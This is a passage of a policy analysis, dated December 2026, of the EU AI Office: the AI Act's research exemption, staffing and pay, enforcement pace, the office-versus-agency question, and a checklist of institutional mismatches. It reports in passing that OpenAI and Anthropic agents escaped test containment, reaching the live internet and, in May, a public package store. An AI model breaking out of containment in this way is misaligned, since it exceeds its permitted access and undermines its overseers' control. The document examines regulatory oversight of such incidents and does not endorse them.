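Lawyers who doubt that the Office can act on the summer's incidents rely on the research exemption, which covers research, testing or development on a model before the company places it on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the Commission's answer that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model.

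Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act product legislation. It centres on placing a product on the market and putting it into service, so he sees no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to an unreleased model. The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a company that waits until launch day to assess a powerful model's risks can hardly control them. But the exemption is in the text, and a court may reject the Commission's narrow reading of it.

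The outcome could depend on which model was running. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models that broke out was Sol, then the company's flagship. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market when the test ran, it would struggle to rely on an exemption for work done before release.

The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. It defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data about it. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well, even though the agents reached the live internet.

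Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the Office could instead examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. Both companies committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. This approach would shift attention from the test to how each company manages the models it sells. However, the Office would still have to show that a broken commitment breached the Act.

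Officials have already acknowledged one missing report. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Soares writes that the company did not submit the report the Act required. If the duty applied, the Act covers at least some incidents during tests, which helps the Commission's argument. The case also shows that the Office may not learn of an incident for months, because it depends on the company to report it.

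### Geography: one regulator for models, many for systems

The Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 EU countries. Christoph contrasts this with EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Critics have accused some of them of applying that law inconsistently, a problem the EU has avoided for general-purpose models.

The AI Act still leaves most AI systems to national authorities, and member states were slow to appoint their national contact points. This year's amendments moved some of the work to the AI Office in Brussels, which now also oversees AI systems whose supplier built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. One office can treat these products more consistently than 27 national ones can. But the change made a team that was already short of people responsible for overseeing some of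 the most widely used AI products in Europe.

### Capacity: staff, money and contracts

In May 2024 the Commission planned for an Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. The Office took about two years to reach that size. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had passed 140, with more than 40 in the AI Safety unit. Stan gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the same unit in July, probably because the two counts used different dates or definitions.

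Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That was three and a half times as many as the EU's two enforcement units had a year later. The AI Office's €46.5 million was also less than half of the British institute's initial funding. Yet the EU's units have legal powers to use, so they must manage correspondence, cases and possible court appeals as well as technical work.

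Pay explains part of the difference. In autumn 2025 Transformer found the Office advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Office was under pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it.

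Senior posts were also hard to fill. Applications for the lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. Some early recruits were strong, including one from Google and one from the British institute. The Office can therefore attract good people, but it has trouble doing so quickly and in large numbers.

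The Commission expects to fill about 40 more enforcement posts in 2027. Under its recruitment notice, it offers one-year contracts, renewable up to six years in total, and may postpone or stop recruitment if the budget falls short. Candidates need two EU languages and must pass a computer-based multiple-choice test, which is an odd requirement for a specialist in AI security. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 staff.

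That would still be well below what the Office's critics want. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in those two units. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Both proposals predate the summer's incidents, and Pour Demain's rests on projected needs, so a founder should treat them as rough judgements.

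The Office can also use outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model, also assists. Contractors can build a test sooner than the Office could recruit a team, but the Office needs enough engineers of its own to judge whether the test is sound, as Stix warned. It also has to check whether a contractor works for the companies whose models it would test.

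### The first hard test

In its first formal requests, in August, the Office asked leading AI companies about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests went to more than 30 providers and set a baseline for routine supervision, which Christoph had recommended in May over waiting for something to go wrong.

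In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. It wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

According to Stanciuc, in early December the Commission was preparing the next step, formal investigations of both companies. Opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

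This pace resembles the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The main duties of the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X that December and fined it €120 million two years later. If the AI cases take as long, the Commission will decide them around the end of 2028. It has to evaluate the AI Office several months before then, so the evaluators may have no finished case to examine.

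Binding commitments could end the cases much sooner. The companies might agree, for instance, to keep agents off the internet during hacking tests until outside experts had checked the test environment. This would reduce the danger, but no court would rule on the research exemption, so the next company could raise the same objection. The Commission could limit that problem by proposing an amendment on internal testing while the cases are open.

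The evidence the Office gathers will be a better measure of its quality than the size of any fine. If its final decisions rely mostly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have already published, the Office has added legal authority but little knowledge. Facts that the companies left out, or results from the Office's own evaluations, would show that its technical staff have made a difference.

### An office or an agency?

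The main argument for putting the Office inside the Commission is speed. The founding decision, published on EUR-Lex, took effect as a matter of urgency before legislators had adopted the AI Act, so that preparations could begin. A separate agency takes longer to set up because it needs its own law, seat, board and director. For example, the Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, and it is due to start supervising financial firms directly in 2028.

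Counting the time spent on legislation makes the advantage smaller. The Office gained its powers over companies in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. An office inside an existing administration can hire and plan early, but it cannot compel anyone until the law gives it that power.

Legal authority is another argument for the Office. The Commission has enforced competition law for decades, and the EU treaties give it a clear role in applying EU law. Since a 1958 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU can delegate to outside bodies. An agency that could recall a frontier model at its own discretion might therefore face a legal challenge. The EU can still give agencies some enforcement powers. Its securities agency, for example, supervises credit-rating companies and can fine them under detailed rules.

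The argument for a separate agency is that it would be further removed from politics. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to pace the technology. Weeks later an office in her own administration sent two of those companies formal questions. This was not improper, but a company may reasonably hope that being helpful in the discussions will make the office more patient with it.

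Trade creates a similar difficulty. The US government has threatened tariffs over European rules for American technology companies, and the commissioners who would approve a fine are also responsible for the EU's trade policy. Brando Benifei told Soares that the Commission must give the Office the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. The Office could be unable to act if it lost that backing.

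However, an agency would not automatically be free of such pressure. National governments would probably sit on its board, and the EU's legislators would set its budget. Lall's findings also give little reason to expect that formal independence alone would make the agency work better. It would also compete with the Commission for the same few engineers.

On this evidence, the EU was right to begin with an office, since an agency founded in 2024 would probably still be hiring its managers. The EU could now gain some of an agency's advantages more cheaply by moving the promotional units elsewhere, protecting the enforcement budget, and publishing the scientific panel's advice before the Commission decides a case. The argument for an agency would be much stronger if the Commission dropped a well-supported case without a convincing explanation. Stix's forecast could still come true, since its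 ten years run until September 2031, a month after the Commission must complete its second review.

### A checklist of mismatches

Each part of the European design is defensible on its own, and most of the trouble comes from how the parts combine. The table lists mismatches that an auditor can look for in any AI institution. New institutions often show some of these mismatches just because they are new, so it helps to record when each was seen and check again a year later.

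| Mismatch | Visible symptom | The EU in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide reach, few staff | Many companies receive questions, but replies pile up and few cases open | At risk: more than 30 providers and about 70 enforcement staff |
| Strong sanctions, weak access to facts | The institution learns of incidents from company blogs or journalists | Present |
| Duties during development, powers tied to sale | Lawyers argue about whether the law applies before anyone has settled the facts | Present |
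| Specialist work, ordinary pay and hiring | Senior posts stay empty and staff leave for similar bodies | Present in 2025, partly better since |
| Long cases, short contracts | New staff have to take over cases halfway through | Possible from 2028 |
| Enforcement beside promotion | Cases concern only companies that the institution does not support | Too early to tell |
| Common rules, separate enforcers | The same product gets different treatment in neighbouring countries | At risk for most AI systems |
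| Legal task, political head | Cases slow down or stop during unrelated negotiations | No clear sign |
| Strong testing team, no legal powers | A company reduces access after a critical report | Not in the EU, but possible in Britain |

When an audit finds several mismatches, the founders should start with those in the mandate, because they take longest to repair and more funding cannot fix them. For example, if a court rules that the AI Act does not cover internal tests, hiring another 40 investigators will not allow the Office to bring a case over those tests.
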